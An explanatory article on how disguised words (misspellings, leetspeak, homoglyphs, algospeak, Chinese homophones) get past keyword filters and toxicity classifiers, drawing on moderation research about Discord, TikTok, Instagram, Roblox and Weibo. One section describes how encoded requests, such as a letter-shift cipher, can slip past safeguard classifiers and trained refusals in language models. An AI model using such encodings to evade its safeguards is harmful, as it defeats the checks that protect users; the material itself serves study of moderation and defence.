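# Disguised words and content filters: from misspelling and algospeak to cipher and low-resource-language jailbreaks

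## How text filters work and why disguised words get through

A text filter is a program that checks writing and stops some of it from reaching its audience. Filters target spam in email, abuse in games and on social networks, and requests to language models for dangerous help. People get past filters by altering or replacing words. They double a letter, put a full stop in the middle of a word, write "h3llo" for "hello" (leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols), or agree on a harmless-looking substitute. Such a change is a disguise when it is meant to hide a text's meaning from a filter but not from the intended reader.

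Two kinds of program do most of the filtering. A keyword filter blocks or flags text that contains strings from a fixed list. A toxicity classifier is a trained model that scores how abusive or harmful a text is. Some services offer both. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes how streamers on Twitch can turn on a machine-learning filter for their chat and add their own list of blocked words.

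### Matching words against a list

The chat service Discord lets the people who run a community build their own keyword filters, as its help pages explain. If a moderator enters the word "idiot", the filter checks each new message for it, ignoring capitalization. When it finds a match, it blocks the message, alerts the moderators or temporarily suspends the sender from chatting. According to *Auto Moderation*, Discord's reference page for developers, a whole-word entry matches only when whitespace surrounds the word. Asterisks allow partial matches. The entry "cat*" matches words that begin with those letters, such as "cat-sitter", "*cat" matches words that end with them, such as "bobcat", and "*ana*" matches the letters anywhere, as in "bananas".

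A whole-word entry for "idiot" doesn't match "idiiot". The moderator can add each new spelling, but Discord allows only 1,000 entries in a custom rule, and even a five-letter word can be misspelled in more ways than that. Discord recommends regular expressions (regex) against deliberate misspellings because one pattern can cover many spellings. Regex is a notation for describing families of strings. A plus sign after a letter means "one or more of these", so "i+d+i+o+t+" matches "idiot", "idiiot" and "idiooot". That pattern still misses "1diot" and "i.diot". The moderator can widen it to accept a 1 for an i and any dots or spaces between the letters, but it will then also match "What did I otherwise miss?", which contains the same five letters in a row if spaces are ignored.

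The best-known failure of keyword filters is blocking innocent text that happens to contain a banned string. It is called the Scunthorpe problem, after a town in England. In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped the town's residents from opening accounts because four consecutive letters of its name spell a vulgar word. AOL then replaced the "u" in the name with an "o". A reader of the RISKS Digest (1996), an internet forum on computer hazards, pointed out that the new spelling contained the equivalent vulgar word in French. Another remembered that a British theatre magazine of the early 1960s had printed the English word with the same substitution, presumably to get it past the official censor of plays.

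The Scunthorpe problem comes from searching for substrings, which are runs of letters anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. A search for whole words would not have blocked the town's name. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls substring search much more dangerous than whole-word search. The problem persists thirty years later. Girdwood (2026), in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*, reported that a games publisher had renamed a fictional god, citing both automated filters and players' comfort at the table.

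Twitter's pornography filter made both errors in 2020. It kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, off the list of trending topics for almost a week while he dominated political news. Misspellings of his name, such as "#cummnings" and "#sackcummimgs", got past the filter and trended instead, according to a Guardian report cited in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*.

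The usual fix for a false alarm is a list of exceptions, and Discord's custom keyword rules accept up to 100. But somebody has to notice that an innocent word is blocked before adding it to the list, and the work of maintaining a filter tends to fall on the people it is supposed to protect. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of moderation tools against ableist hate, one participant described constantly adding new variations to a word list. Another found that a preset filter on Twitch hid words that did not seem offensive. A third entered the keywords of a comment that one account kept posting, but the account was still able to post it.

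Better tools do not remove this labour. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build personal filters by writing rules, labelling examples or instructing a language model. Participants had difficulty refining their first attempts with all three methods.

Discord keeps its ready-made word lists secret so that people with bad intentions cannot plan around them, but users can still learn by trial and error what gets through. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) collected about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. The live filter had replaced parts of 88,273 of them, roughly 4%, with hash signs, which show writers what was blocked. Among 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before, the study found people respelling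 words, splitting them across several lines and testing what would pass.

### Turning text into a score

A classifier learns from examples instead of relying on a moderator's list. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) includes a simple baseline that combines the two approaches by using a word list with scores learned from comments that moderators have already accepted or rejected. Each word's score is the number of rejected comments containing it divided by the number of all comments containing it, and a new comment gets the score of its highest-scoring word. If moderators rejected 90 of the 100 training comments that contained "idiot", any later comment with that word scores at least 0.9. The list includes only words that occur in more than 10 training comments (more than 100 in the largest collection), so a newly invented spelling has no entry and does not raise the comment's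 score.

Neural classifiers process the whole text and not just its worst word, but many of them also begin by splitting it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which selects a list of values called the token's vector. The network receives these vectors instead of the letters.

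Frequency decides what goes into the vocabulary. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (roughly, single characters) and repeatedly joins the commonest neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as one token and rare strings stay in pieces. Tokens built this way do not cross a space, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes, so a space inside a word always forces a different split. The effect on a mild insult looks like this, with token splits from an imaginary vocabulary:

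| Text | Whole-word entry "idiot" | Tokens (imaginary vocabulary) |
|---|---|---|
| you idiot | match | you + idiot |
| you idiiot | no match | you + id + ii + ot |
| you id iot | no match | you + id + iot |

Real tokenizers do this too. Most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined split the old spelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all". *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", normally a single token, which a typo with one extra "s" splits into the rude fragment "ass" and "sembly". Misspelling also makes the input longer. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), heavy typing errors lengthened the token sequences of BERT, an older language model, by up to about 30%.

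The size of this effect is less settled than its mechanism. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers and gave them easy questions in altered spelling. Typos, scanning errors and similar noise reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Increasing one model from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, only reduced the average drop in accuracy across all kinds of alteration from 26% to 22%. *LiteToken* altered one token at a time and found drops of just 1.78% and 0.98% in two larger models of the Qwen family. The tests differ too much in severity for a direct comparison, and neither measured a toxicity classifier. Together they suggest that broken tokens make a word harder to recognise but not unrecognisable, and that the effect varies a good deal between models.

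Someone has to set a threshold for how high a score is too high. The system in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* uses two thresholds. It rejects comments that score above the upper one, accepts those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a moderator. The gap between the thresholds depends on how many comments the moderators have time to read, for example 20% of the day's comments.

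A site might automatically reject comments that score above 80% for toxicity, accept those below 30%, and send the rest to a moderator. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) found that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, gave a comment ending in "you're an idiot" a score of 84%, but gave the same comment 20% when "idiot" was spelled "idiiot". On such a site, the extra letter would change the outcome from automatic rejection to automatic acceptance, with no review by a moderator.

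### Counting the errors

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it catch more harmful text but also flag more harmless text, so a single figure cannot describe its performance. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of correctly flagged items that the filter misses once someone disguises them.

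If a test set has 200 harmful comments and 800 harmless ones, and a filter flags 160 of the harmful comments and 24 of the harmless ones, its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 3%. The testers then disguise the 160 harmful comments it caught, and 120 of them get through, so the attack success rate is 75%. This rate excludes the 40 harmful comments that the filter missed from the start, because they got through without any disguise. A poor filter can therefore have a low attack success rate. If it catches only 10 of the 200 harmful comments in plain spelling and still catches 9 of those in disguise, its attack success rate is 10%, but its recall is only 5%.

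False positive rates also have to be considered alongside message volume. Roblox's chat filter handles billions of messages a day. If a billion of those are harmless, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would mean a million wrongly masked messages daily. Kaushik and Hasan counted 88,273 masked messages, but that count alone isn't enough to calculate recall or a false positive rate. Someone also has to label which masked messages were harmless and which harmful messages the filter missed.

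### Writer, filter and reader

Every case so far involves a writer who composes a text, a filter that checks it, and a reader who receives it. A disguise works when the reader can recover the meaning but the filter cannot. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) similarly describes how misspelled words in spam evade the filter so that the message still reaches the recipient.

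Disguised words can get past a keyword filter because it compares character codes, whereas a person sees the shapes on the screen, hears how a word would sound and knows what the conversation is about. For example, the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same but have different codes (such lookalikes are called homoglyphs). A word containing the wrong one looks normal to a reader but fails an exact match.

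A disguise can also fail because readers don't understand it. "Idiiot" is easy to read. If the writer replaces every letter with a random symbol, a keyword filter will find no match, but readers won't recognize the insult either. The writer therefore has to keep the word readable to people, and a filter for human conversation only has to recover the words those people can.

### When the reader is a language model

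In a conversation with a chatbot, the writer is the person typing and the reader is the language model. Developers can place safeguards at three points. At the input, a separate model called a safeguard classifier checks the request before the language model receives it. At the output, a classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. The third safeguard is in the language model itself, which its developers train to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should refuse.

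The gap between reader and filter also appears when both are machines. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes safeguard classifiers that cannot interpret encoded text, although the language model behind them can. One explanation it gives is that the two may have learned from different data. In its example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet. Few people would read a chat message in that form, so the disguise would be useless between two people, but a writer can use it with a language model that can read it.

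Trained refusals complicate the division into three parties, because the filter and the reader are then the same network. A disguise works there only if the model can still follow the request but its training no longer leads it to refuse, as happens with some encoded requests. A classifier that checks the output can judge a plainly spelt answer without understanding the disguised question that produced it, but it loses this advantage if the answer is also disguised.

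## Finding out who disguises words and why

A filter that recognizes a disguised word treats it like the plain spelling. If it wrongly blocked harmless posts with the plain spelling, it will now also block harmless posts that used the disguise to get past it. Suppose 1,000 posts a day contain a respelled sexual term, 900 from sex educators and 100 from accounts selling pornography, and the filter blocks every post with the plain spelling. Once it recognizes the respellings, it blocks all 1,000 posts, including the educators' 900. The attack success rate, which counts only harmful posts, drops to zero. The false positive rate rises, but the filter's owner will notice only if the test set includes harmless posts in disguised spelling.

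The owner therefore needs to know who is disguising words before deciding how to respond. Spammers and extremists do it, but so do news organisations and people talking about their own lives. Some have motives unrelated to filters, such as keeping posts out of other users' searches, which Feshbach (2023) lists in a linguistics thesis on self-censorship.

### Creators who expect to lose their videos

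On social media, disguising words is called algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak" (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024, *Among the New Words*). The term covers respellings and substitute words that users adopt to avoid real or supposed automated moderation. It seems to date from 2021 and became widely known in 2022. Some of the vocabulary is older than the term. "Unalive", which can mean "kill", "die" or "dead", owes its popularity to a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon in which a character uses it to avoid saying "kill".

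Most research on algospeak concerns TikTok, a video app whose recommendation algorithm decides which videos reach a large audience. Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023). To find them, they collected 70 algospeak terms from news stories and social media, searched TikTok for people who used the terms, and wrote to 198 creators. The interviewees were aged 19 to 32, had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers, and lived in the United States (15), Britain (2) and Canada (2).

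Their subjects ranged from sex education and autism to books and pole dancing. They wrote "seggs" for "sex", "auti$m" for "autism" and "le$bean" for "lesbian". Some, including creators who promoted products, wrote "blink in lio" for "link in bio", an invitation to follow a link in their profile.

Most of the 19 had received at least one notice that a video broke TikTok's rules. Some had videos removed or were temporarily banned from uploading, and a few lost their accounts. The creators considered all these videos harmless. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, had a video removed for harassment after writing out the word "harassment", but it stayed up when the word was partly masked. From experiences like this, most of the creators concluded that TikTok scans captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords and ignores the context. A few also labelled videos "fake body"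 when they showed some skin, hoping the moderation system would treat the body as fake.

The researchers excluded videos with graphic nudity, violence or extremism, so they were unlikely to interview anyone hiding serious violations. They also relied on the creators' own descriptions of what TikTok had removed. The interviews are good evidence of why people with harmless videos disguise words, but they don't show how many disguised posts are harmless.

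Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, compare TikTok creators' disguised words to an avoidance register, a way of speaking that people use where custom forbids certain words. Creators most often disguised words about race, gender and sex. But they also disguised words in videos that ran little risk of removal, to be inventive, to comment on society or to signal their politics.

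A disguised word can take on a use unrelated to avoiding filters. In *How do people use self-censorship*, an interview with the Illinois News Bureau, Calhoun explained that TikTok's text-to-speech voice had mispronounced "le$bean" as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple's video made the phrase popular, and lesbian users began to describe themselves with it. A filter that treats "le dollar bean" as evidence of evasion will flag these users for stating their identity.

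Professional newsrooms disguise words too. Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, found that TikTok flagged some of its videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately, according to *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs can get around TikTok's content moderation system*. Its staff now put symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words, but avoid substitute words because viewers from another language or culture may not understand them.

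### A community that Instagram meant to restrict

Instagram dealt with a riskier group, online communities that promote disordered eating as an acceptable way to live. In 2012 it blocked searches for several of the hashtags these communities used, as the Daily Dot reported, and attached warnings to others.

*#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from these communities, dated 2011 to 2014. Members had respelled the restricted hashtags, and the respellings became more complex over time. Posts under the new spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community. A search could now turn up dozens of unrestricted variants. A former member, 17 and in recovery, told BuzzFeed News (*Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*) that the restriction had almost made things worse,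 because a couple of hashtags had become hundreds. Engagement with the hashtags also grew, but Instagram itself was growing quickly in those years, so it is hard to say how much of that growth the restriction caused.

These users were evading a rule that Instagram had good reason to make, but many of them were also in danger, which affects the choice of remedy. If Instagram had blocked each new spelling, users would have kept inventing others. The researchers suggested letting people search for the terms but showing them links to help organisations, or suggesting hashtags about recovery in place of similar terms. Both ideas still require software that recognises the respellings, but they use it to offer help to the person searching.

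Such software would miss some people. Gerrard (2018) found in *Beyond the hashtag* that some of this material has no hashtag, and a longer list of spellings cannot catch a word the writer has left out.

### Captions written for another platform's rules

Interviews can explain motives, but counting disguised words takes a large body of text. For *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) downloaded 200,913 Chinese "movie recaps" from 96 YouTube channels. In these videos, a narrator retells the plot of a film. They suit the purpose because they have captions throughout and many describe violence or crime. The creators usually alter a word in the caption but not in the narration.

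The captions were part of the video image, so Zhao first used software to turn them into text. Zhao then used GPT-4o, a language model, to find words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and to guess the original words. In one caption, for example, the word for "elf" (*jingling*) had the letter L in place of its second character. Zhao checked the guesses by hand, going back to the full caption or the video when a word was ambiguous, and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

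About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Even the words in the dictionary usually appeared in plain form. The last row of the table totals Zhao's counts for all 15 topics.

| Topic | Altered | Left plain | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
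| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| All topics | 89,765 | 3,223,910 | 2.7% |

These figures are a minimum because Zhao did not count words that creators had split, skipped or replaced with a euphemism, such as "Uncle Hat" for the police. The habit also varied between channels, with about 30% altering more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

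Creators of movie recaps seem to disguise words such as "first" because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best". Platforms enforce the ban on merchants, and the creators seem to have adopted it even though recaps are not advertisements. Zhao looked at this more closely using the 498 videos that contained a paid promotion. In those videos, creators altered 3.0% of the "most" and "first" words, against 2.2% in other videos posted by the same channels on the same days. They altered words about the police less often in videos with a promotion (1.3%) than in those without (3.3%). Overall, videos with a promotion had a slightly lower rate of alteration. With so few of these videos, the differences between topics are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that creators take more care with a word when they know of an actual rule against it.

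Where no clear rule exists, creators have to guess, and some turn to commercial tools advertised as detecting sensitive words. Zhao ran two of these tools on a 5% sample of the captions, after restoring the original words. The sample contained 171 words that creators had altered, and the tools flagged only 61 of them. They also raised thousands of flags on words that creators had not altered.

Zhao found the videos on YouTube, but YouTube's rules may have little to do with the spelling. Of the 96 channels, 73 also operated on Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, where they usually had far more followers. Zhao suggests that creators make one version for every platform, so the strictest platform has the most influence on how they write. Zhao could not verify which platform's moderation the creators had in mind. If the explanation is right, disguised words can become common on a site whose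 filter has never blocked the plain ones, and relaxing that filter will not bring the plain ones back. The site's owner would also be wrong to treat every altered word as an attempt to evade the site's own rules.

The dictionary contained very few altered names of political leaders and few terms for other subjects that Chinese censors restrict heavily. Zhao suspects that creators avoid those subjects altogether. The number of disguised words is therefore a poor guide to what people are most afraid to discuss.

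### Whether platforms penalise the avoided words

Douyin says much of this is unnecessary. Its vice president, Liang Li, said that the word restrictions applied only to e-commerce, and he called it a rumour that users must replace "money" with *mi*, the word for rice. In 2022 a TikTok spokeswoman likewise told the *New York Times* that users' fears were misplaced and that many popular videos discussed subjects close to sex.

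Creators' own evidence varies in strength. A notice from TikTok shows that it penalised a particular video, but not which word was responsible, or whether any word was. The creator who masked "harassment" had stronger evidence from comparing two versions, but a single comparison cannot rule out chance, a human moderator's decision or a complaint from another user. Another creator reported uploading a video on LGBTQ issues 11 times before it reached TikTok's main feed, by which time it contained a lot of algospeak. The wording may have made the difference, or the eleventh attempt may have succeeded by chance.

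Shadowbanning, in which a platform shows a post to fewer people without telling its author, is even harder to establish. Five of the 19 creators Klug and colleagues interviewed felt it had happened to them. Three others thought creators might be blaming hidden penalties for ordinary low view counts, and one of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

A larger survey, *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024), covered 627 British users who had posted on the app. In the weighted sample, 12.8% reported having content removed and 14.1% reported having it suppressed. The survey gave low view counts as an example of possible suppression, so the second figure partly measures how users interpreted them. About a third of those who ticked "other" for the kind of content suppressed said they didn't know the reason.

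Respondents' beliefs about censorship did not clearly match their own experience. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to think that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they had posted on the subject or reported losing such posts. With only 24 nonbinary respondents, the survey could have missed a modest difference. Ungless and colleagues found similar mismatches in other groups, and suggest that some beliefs come from hearing about other people's experiences.

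In the survey, disabled respondents reported more removals and more suppression than others, even among people who had posted on controversial subjects. This is consistent with complaints of unequal treatment, but it too is based on users' reports, which do not identify the cause. Asked why TikTok might remove posts that broke no rule, respondents thought the most likely reason was that other users had reported the posts. If they are right, changing a word to get past a filter would not address the main cause of these removals.

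Some evidence does not depend on users' impressions. TikTok acknowledges that it can keep videos out of its main feed if it considers them too shocking for a general audience. In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people, among others. TikTok has therefore suppressed videos without notice, but in that case the moderators were acting on who appeared in the video, so respelling a word would not have helped.

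There is also direct evidence that TikTok recognised a few disguised terms. In June 2022, the interviewers searched the app for their 70 examples. For three of them, "ouid" (weed) and two puns on "suicide", TikTok showed no videos and instead displayed a reminder of its rules or a helpline number. Blocking a search is a different measure from hiding a video in the feed, though.

In a proper test, an experimenter would make pairs of videos that differ only in whether a word is plain or disguised, post them at random from comparable accounts, and compare removals and views. The test would need many pairs, because two similar videos can get vastly different numbers of views by chance. None of the studies described here ran such a test. Zhao's millions of plain words cannot replace one, because the collection includes only videos that were still on YouTube, and YouTube may not be the platform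 that worried the creators.

There is good evidence that TikTok has removed harmless videos and has sometimes limited the reach of others without saying so. The evidence is much weaker for the common belief that just mentioning death or sex will make a video lose its audience. A platform could settle the question for its own users by comparing how its systems treated plain and disguised versions of the same words. Publishing the results would probably be more persuasive than another denial. Douyin's creators kept altering words after the company told them they didn't need to, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust.

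The belief can spread without any change in the filter. The DePaulia, a student newspaper in Chicago, published an opinion piece in 2026 reporting that many TikTok users felt they had to censor themselves more carefully after American investors took control of the app that January. Their feeling is not evidence of what the new owners did. Hughes and colleagues describe people disguising words on Tumblr, which they say does not monitor text at all.

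### What ordinary speakers gain and lose

People whose income depends on an audience can have good reason to disguise words even when they are unsure of the danger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a banned account or a sudden fall in views can be very hard to recover from, and creators have few ways to appeal, whereas disguising a word takes little effort. They also argue that a ban on all mention of death or self-harm would prevent people in a crisis from finding others who have been through the same thing. On this view, people use algospeak to protect themselves from bad moderation, and the remedy is better moderation.

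Several creators, however, told the interviewers that they resented having to use algospeak, and one complained of spending more time dodging the moderation system than making useful videos. Audiences sometimes find the substitutes funny, which helps a comedian but not someone discussing a war. The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM* gives the example of a commenter who called for a boycott of a cosmetics company for "unaliving watermelon people". The comment accused the company of supporting the killing of Palestinians, for whom the watermelon is a symbol. Other users took a screenshot of the comment and mocked it.

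In *Say what?*, Grierson (2026) argues that such language trivialises important subjects and causes misunderstandings, and that it may be used to avoid restrictions that do not exist. Dash (2026) makes a similar case in *We are going to kill "unalive"* and notes that people now say "unalived" aloud, even in speech that no algorithm monitors. Dash accepts content warnings and abbreviations that spare readers a distressing word, but objects to changing one's language to suit a platform. Dash recommends using the plain word and accepting that this may take some sacrifice, which is harder for someone who has already lost videos.

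Dash also identifies a harm to people who had no part in the dispute. Many users set up their own filters to avoid subjects that distress them. Someone who has lost a relative to suicide might mute "suicide" but still see "unalive" in post after post, because a word chosen to evade the platform's filter also evades the reader's. The reader can mute "unalive" too, but then faces the same endless task as moderators who add misspellings of insults one at a time.

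A platform could take over some of that work by also applying each user's mute list to known respellings. A post containing one would disappear for people who had muted the subject but remain visible to everyone else. The platform would not have to decide whether the post was harmful, but creators would have to trust that it was not also using the disguised words it recognised to reduce their audience.

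## Sorting disguises by what they change and what they cost the reader

How to undo a disguise depends on what the writer changed: the characters in a word, the spaces around it, how its sounds are spelled, the choice of word, or the whole text. A program that turns digits back into letters can recover "idiot" from "1d1ot", but it can't decode "unalive", which has no substituted characters. The examples below apply each change to the same mild insult, "you idiot".

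| What changes | Disguised insult | What it can get past | What the reader must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | you 1d!ot | Keyword filters, and classifiers that split the word into unfamiliar tokens | What letters look like |
| Word boundaries | youidiot | Whole-word filters, and classifiers that look up each word | The words, well enough to separate them |
| Sound | yoo iddyut | Keyword filters | How the words sound |
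| Vocabulary | you teapot | Keyword filters, and classifiers that don't know the code | That "teapot" means "idiot" here |
| Whole text | brx lglrw | Any filter that cannot decode it | The cipher (each letter moves three places along the alphabet) |

Writers combine these changes, and one kind of disguise can turn into another. "Le$bean" began as a change of characters and became a change of vocabulary once people said "le dollar bean" aloud.

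### Characters

Leetspeak is older than the web. In the 1980s, people used home computers to dial into bulletin boards, where they left messages and swapped files. "Leet" is short for "elite", a status some boards gave trusted users, with access to restricted files and chat rooms. According to Dictionary.com's entry *1337* (which is "leet" in digits), users first shortened words for convenience. When administrators cracked down on forbidden material, users put in digits and symbols to avoid detection, and sometimes just to be different.

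People can read light leetspeak without learning it. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested Spanish students who had no knowledge of it. The students were shown a string such as "M4T3R14L" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and then the word "MATERIAL". They pressed a button to say whether what they saw was a real word. In the second of two experiments, they took an average of 563 milliseconds to respond after the leetspeak version, 558 after the plain word, and 607 after a version with wrong letters, such as "MOTURUOL". The five-millisecond difference between leetspeak and the plain word was too small to distinguish from chance. Symbols that resemble letters worked just as well as digits. However, the experiments used single words with only some letters replaced, and Perea and colleagues suspect that several digits in a row would be harder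 to read.

Homoglyphs such as the Cyrillic "а" can take no extra effort to read. Fraudsters use them to imitate the addresses of well-known websites. Less exact lookalikes are also easy to read. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), Eger, Şahin and colleagues asked six people to restore sentences in which a program had replaced up to 80% of the characters with similar ones. On average, they recovered at least 93% of the characters, even in the hardest condition. Numbers gave them particular trouble. In one sentence, "3,000 workers" had become "3,080 workers", and a reader can't tell that the 8 is a disguised zero.

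An unusual character is weak evidence of evasion, because people also use stylised letters as decoration. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives an example sentence containing emoji and the word "love" in ornamental letters. A person would count 8 words in it, but three programs that linguists use to count words found 9, 13 and 13.

If a writer puts an invisible character, such as a zero-width space or a zero-width joiner, in the middle of "idiot", readers see the ordinary word but an exact match fails. A filter can delete such characters before it looks for words, as *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) proposes, but it should do so on its own copy of the text because they also have legitimate uses. The zero-width joiner, for example, makes a device show neighbouring emoji as one. The black bird emoji is a bird, a joiner and a black square, and without the joiner readers would see a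 bird and a square.

Words with missing or reordered letters are harder to read. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, compiled ten automatic ways to alter text, nearly all of which leave it readable. They argue that social media users are more likely to make these changes than to look for synonyms that fool a particular classifier, because finding those synonyms requires knowledge of the classifier. Their program turns "harmless" into "hrmlss" by removing the vowels, as people do in text messages, and into "hmarsels" by shuffling every letter except the first and last. They included a shuffle of all the letters for completeness but did not expect people to read the result well.

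*BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) confirmed that expectation. Its 27 paid participants, asked to restore altered sentences, struggled with fully shuffled words. When two heavy alterations were combined, they sometimes produced a plausible sentence that was wrong, so a writer who goes this far gets past the filter but risks being misread. For example, one participant saw a headline beginning "china gives us regulators access" in the altered form "hainc geive us regulafors essacf" and restored it as "hain gives us regulators escape".

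### Word boundaries

Removing the space from "you idiot" turns two familiar words into one unfamiliar string, while adding a space, as in "id iot", splits a word into two fragments. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) treated these changes separately from misspelling because they also alter how many words a sentence appears to have. Of the seven hate speech detectors they tested, those that worked from short runs of characters resisted disguises better than those that worked from whole words. The run "idiot" is still present in "youidiot", but a word-based detector may treat the joined string as an unknown word.

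Readers can usually restore missing spaces because they know the words. Ancient Greek and Latin scribes often wrote without spaces, and hashtags omit them today, so a missing space is no sign of bad intent. But some strings have more than one reading. "Nowhere" could be "now here", and while people use context to choose, a program that splits text with a dictionary will find both. *All You Need is "Leet"* acknowledges this difficulty.

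The Roblox users who split words across several lines went further by putting the breaks between messages. A filter that checks one message at a time never receives the complete word, but other players see the pieces one above another.

### Sound

English has many ways to spell the same sound, so a writer can change most of the letters in a word and leave its pronunciation recognisable. One test sentence in Keller and colleagues' experiment was "Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar", for "A man is driving a car". People restored sentences like this better than the researchers' program did, although the best version of the program matched people's overall performance across all the disguises.

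The effect of sound-based spelling on classifiers is less certain. Eger and Benz tried ten changes on the language model RoBERTa, and sound-based spelling did the least damage, lowering performance by at most 10 percentage points. Keller and colleagues later judged those respellings too weak, with too few changes in each word, so the test may have underestimated how well sound-based spelling works as a disguise.

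Chinese offers far more scope for swapping words that sound alike. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) counted 12,166 different characters in a collection of posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. Those characters had only 419 different sounds if tone is ignored. Weibo users were already using this overlap to complain about censorship. They wrote "river crab" (*héxiè*) because it sounds almost the same as "harmonise" (*héxié*), a slang word for censoring. Blocking "river crab" also blocks posts about real crabs. To understand the disguise, the reader has to know the slang as well as the sound.

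### How long homophones lasted on Weibo

Once a substitute becomes popular, a censor can add it to the list. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues therefore wrote a program to keep the substitutes changing. It splits a censored keyword into characters, finds other characters with the same sounds, ranks the combinations by how common their characters are, and picks one at random from the top 20. The resulting word often has no meaning of its own.

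The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored. They posted each one twice from new accounts, once in its original wording and once with homophones in place of the censored keywords. For the next 48 hours, they checked every minute which posts were still visible.

| | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts tried | 608 | 608 |
| Appeared on the site | 552 | 576 |
| Deleted individually | 31 | 177 |
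| Average time before deletion | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |
| Gone within 48 hours for any reason | 226 | 239 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Slightly more of the altered posts than the unaltered ones appeared on Weibo, and the altered posts that Weibo deleted lasted about three times as long. But Weibo eventually censored both versions at about the same rate.

The threefold difference also applies only to posts that Weibo deleted one by one. The averages leave out another 195 original posts and 62 altered ones that disappeared because Weibo blocked or froze the accounts behind them. The result therefore does not show that homophones triple the life of every censored post. More than half the original posts survived, even though Weibo had censored them before. The researchers suggest that the censors cared less about accounts with no followers, or about old news.

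To test whether readers could follow the altered posts, the researchers recruited 22 people online, asking for native Chinese speakers. Three people read each post. They reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings (2.85%), and at least two of the three readers understood 605 of the 608 posts. Yet readers guessed all the original keywords in 29.55% of readings, and at least half the keywords in 59.81%. Many evidently felt they had understood a post without working out exactly which words had been replaced.

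The instructions made the task easier than real life in some ways by telling participants that homophones had replaced some words, which a Weibo user would have to notice. But participants also lacked context that a Weibo user might have, since they did not follow the original writers and some posts were not recent. Of the three posts that confused most of their readers, two concerned events from 2013, and the homophones had replaced the key words of the story.

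Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues then estimated that if Weibo simply blocked the homophones, it would also block about 47,000 innocent posts a day for each censored keyword. For the 422 keywords in the study, that comes to nearly 20 million posts, or a fifth of everything people wrote on Weibo in a day. If Weibo had people check the matches instead, one person reviewing 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours a day for each keyword. Covering all 422 would take about 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

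The estimate assumes, reasonably for 2015, that a filter can only match strings and that a human must review every doubtful case. A language model can now do part of the sorting from the rest of the sentence, much as Zhao used GPT-4o to guess the words behind altered captions. The number of innocent matches is still a good reason not to put every possible homophone on a list.

### Vocabulary

Swapping one word for another is much older than content filters. The nineteenth-century Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin wrote allegories to get criticism past the tsar's censors and called the method Aesopian language, after Aesop's fables. Soviet authors continued the practice. Their censors were educated people who might see through an allegory, whereas "unalive" only has to get past a program, and almost all readers understand it.

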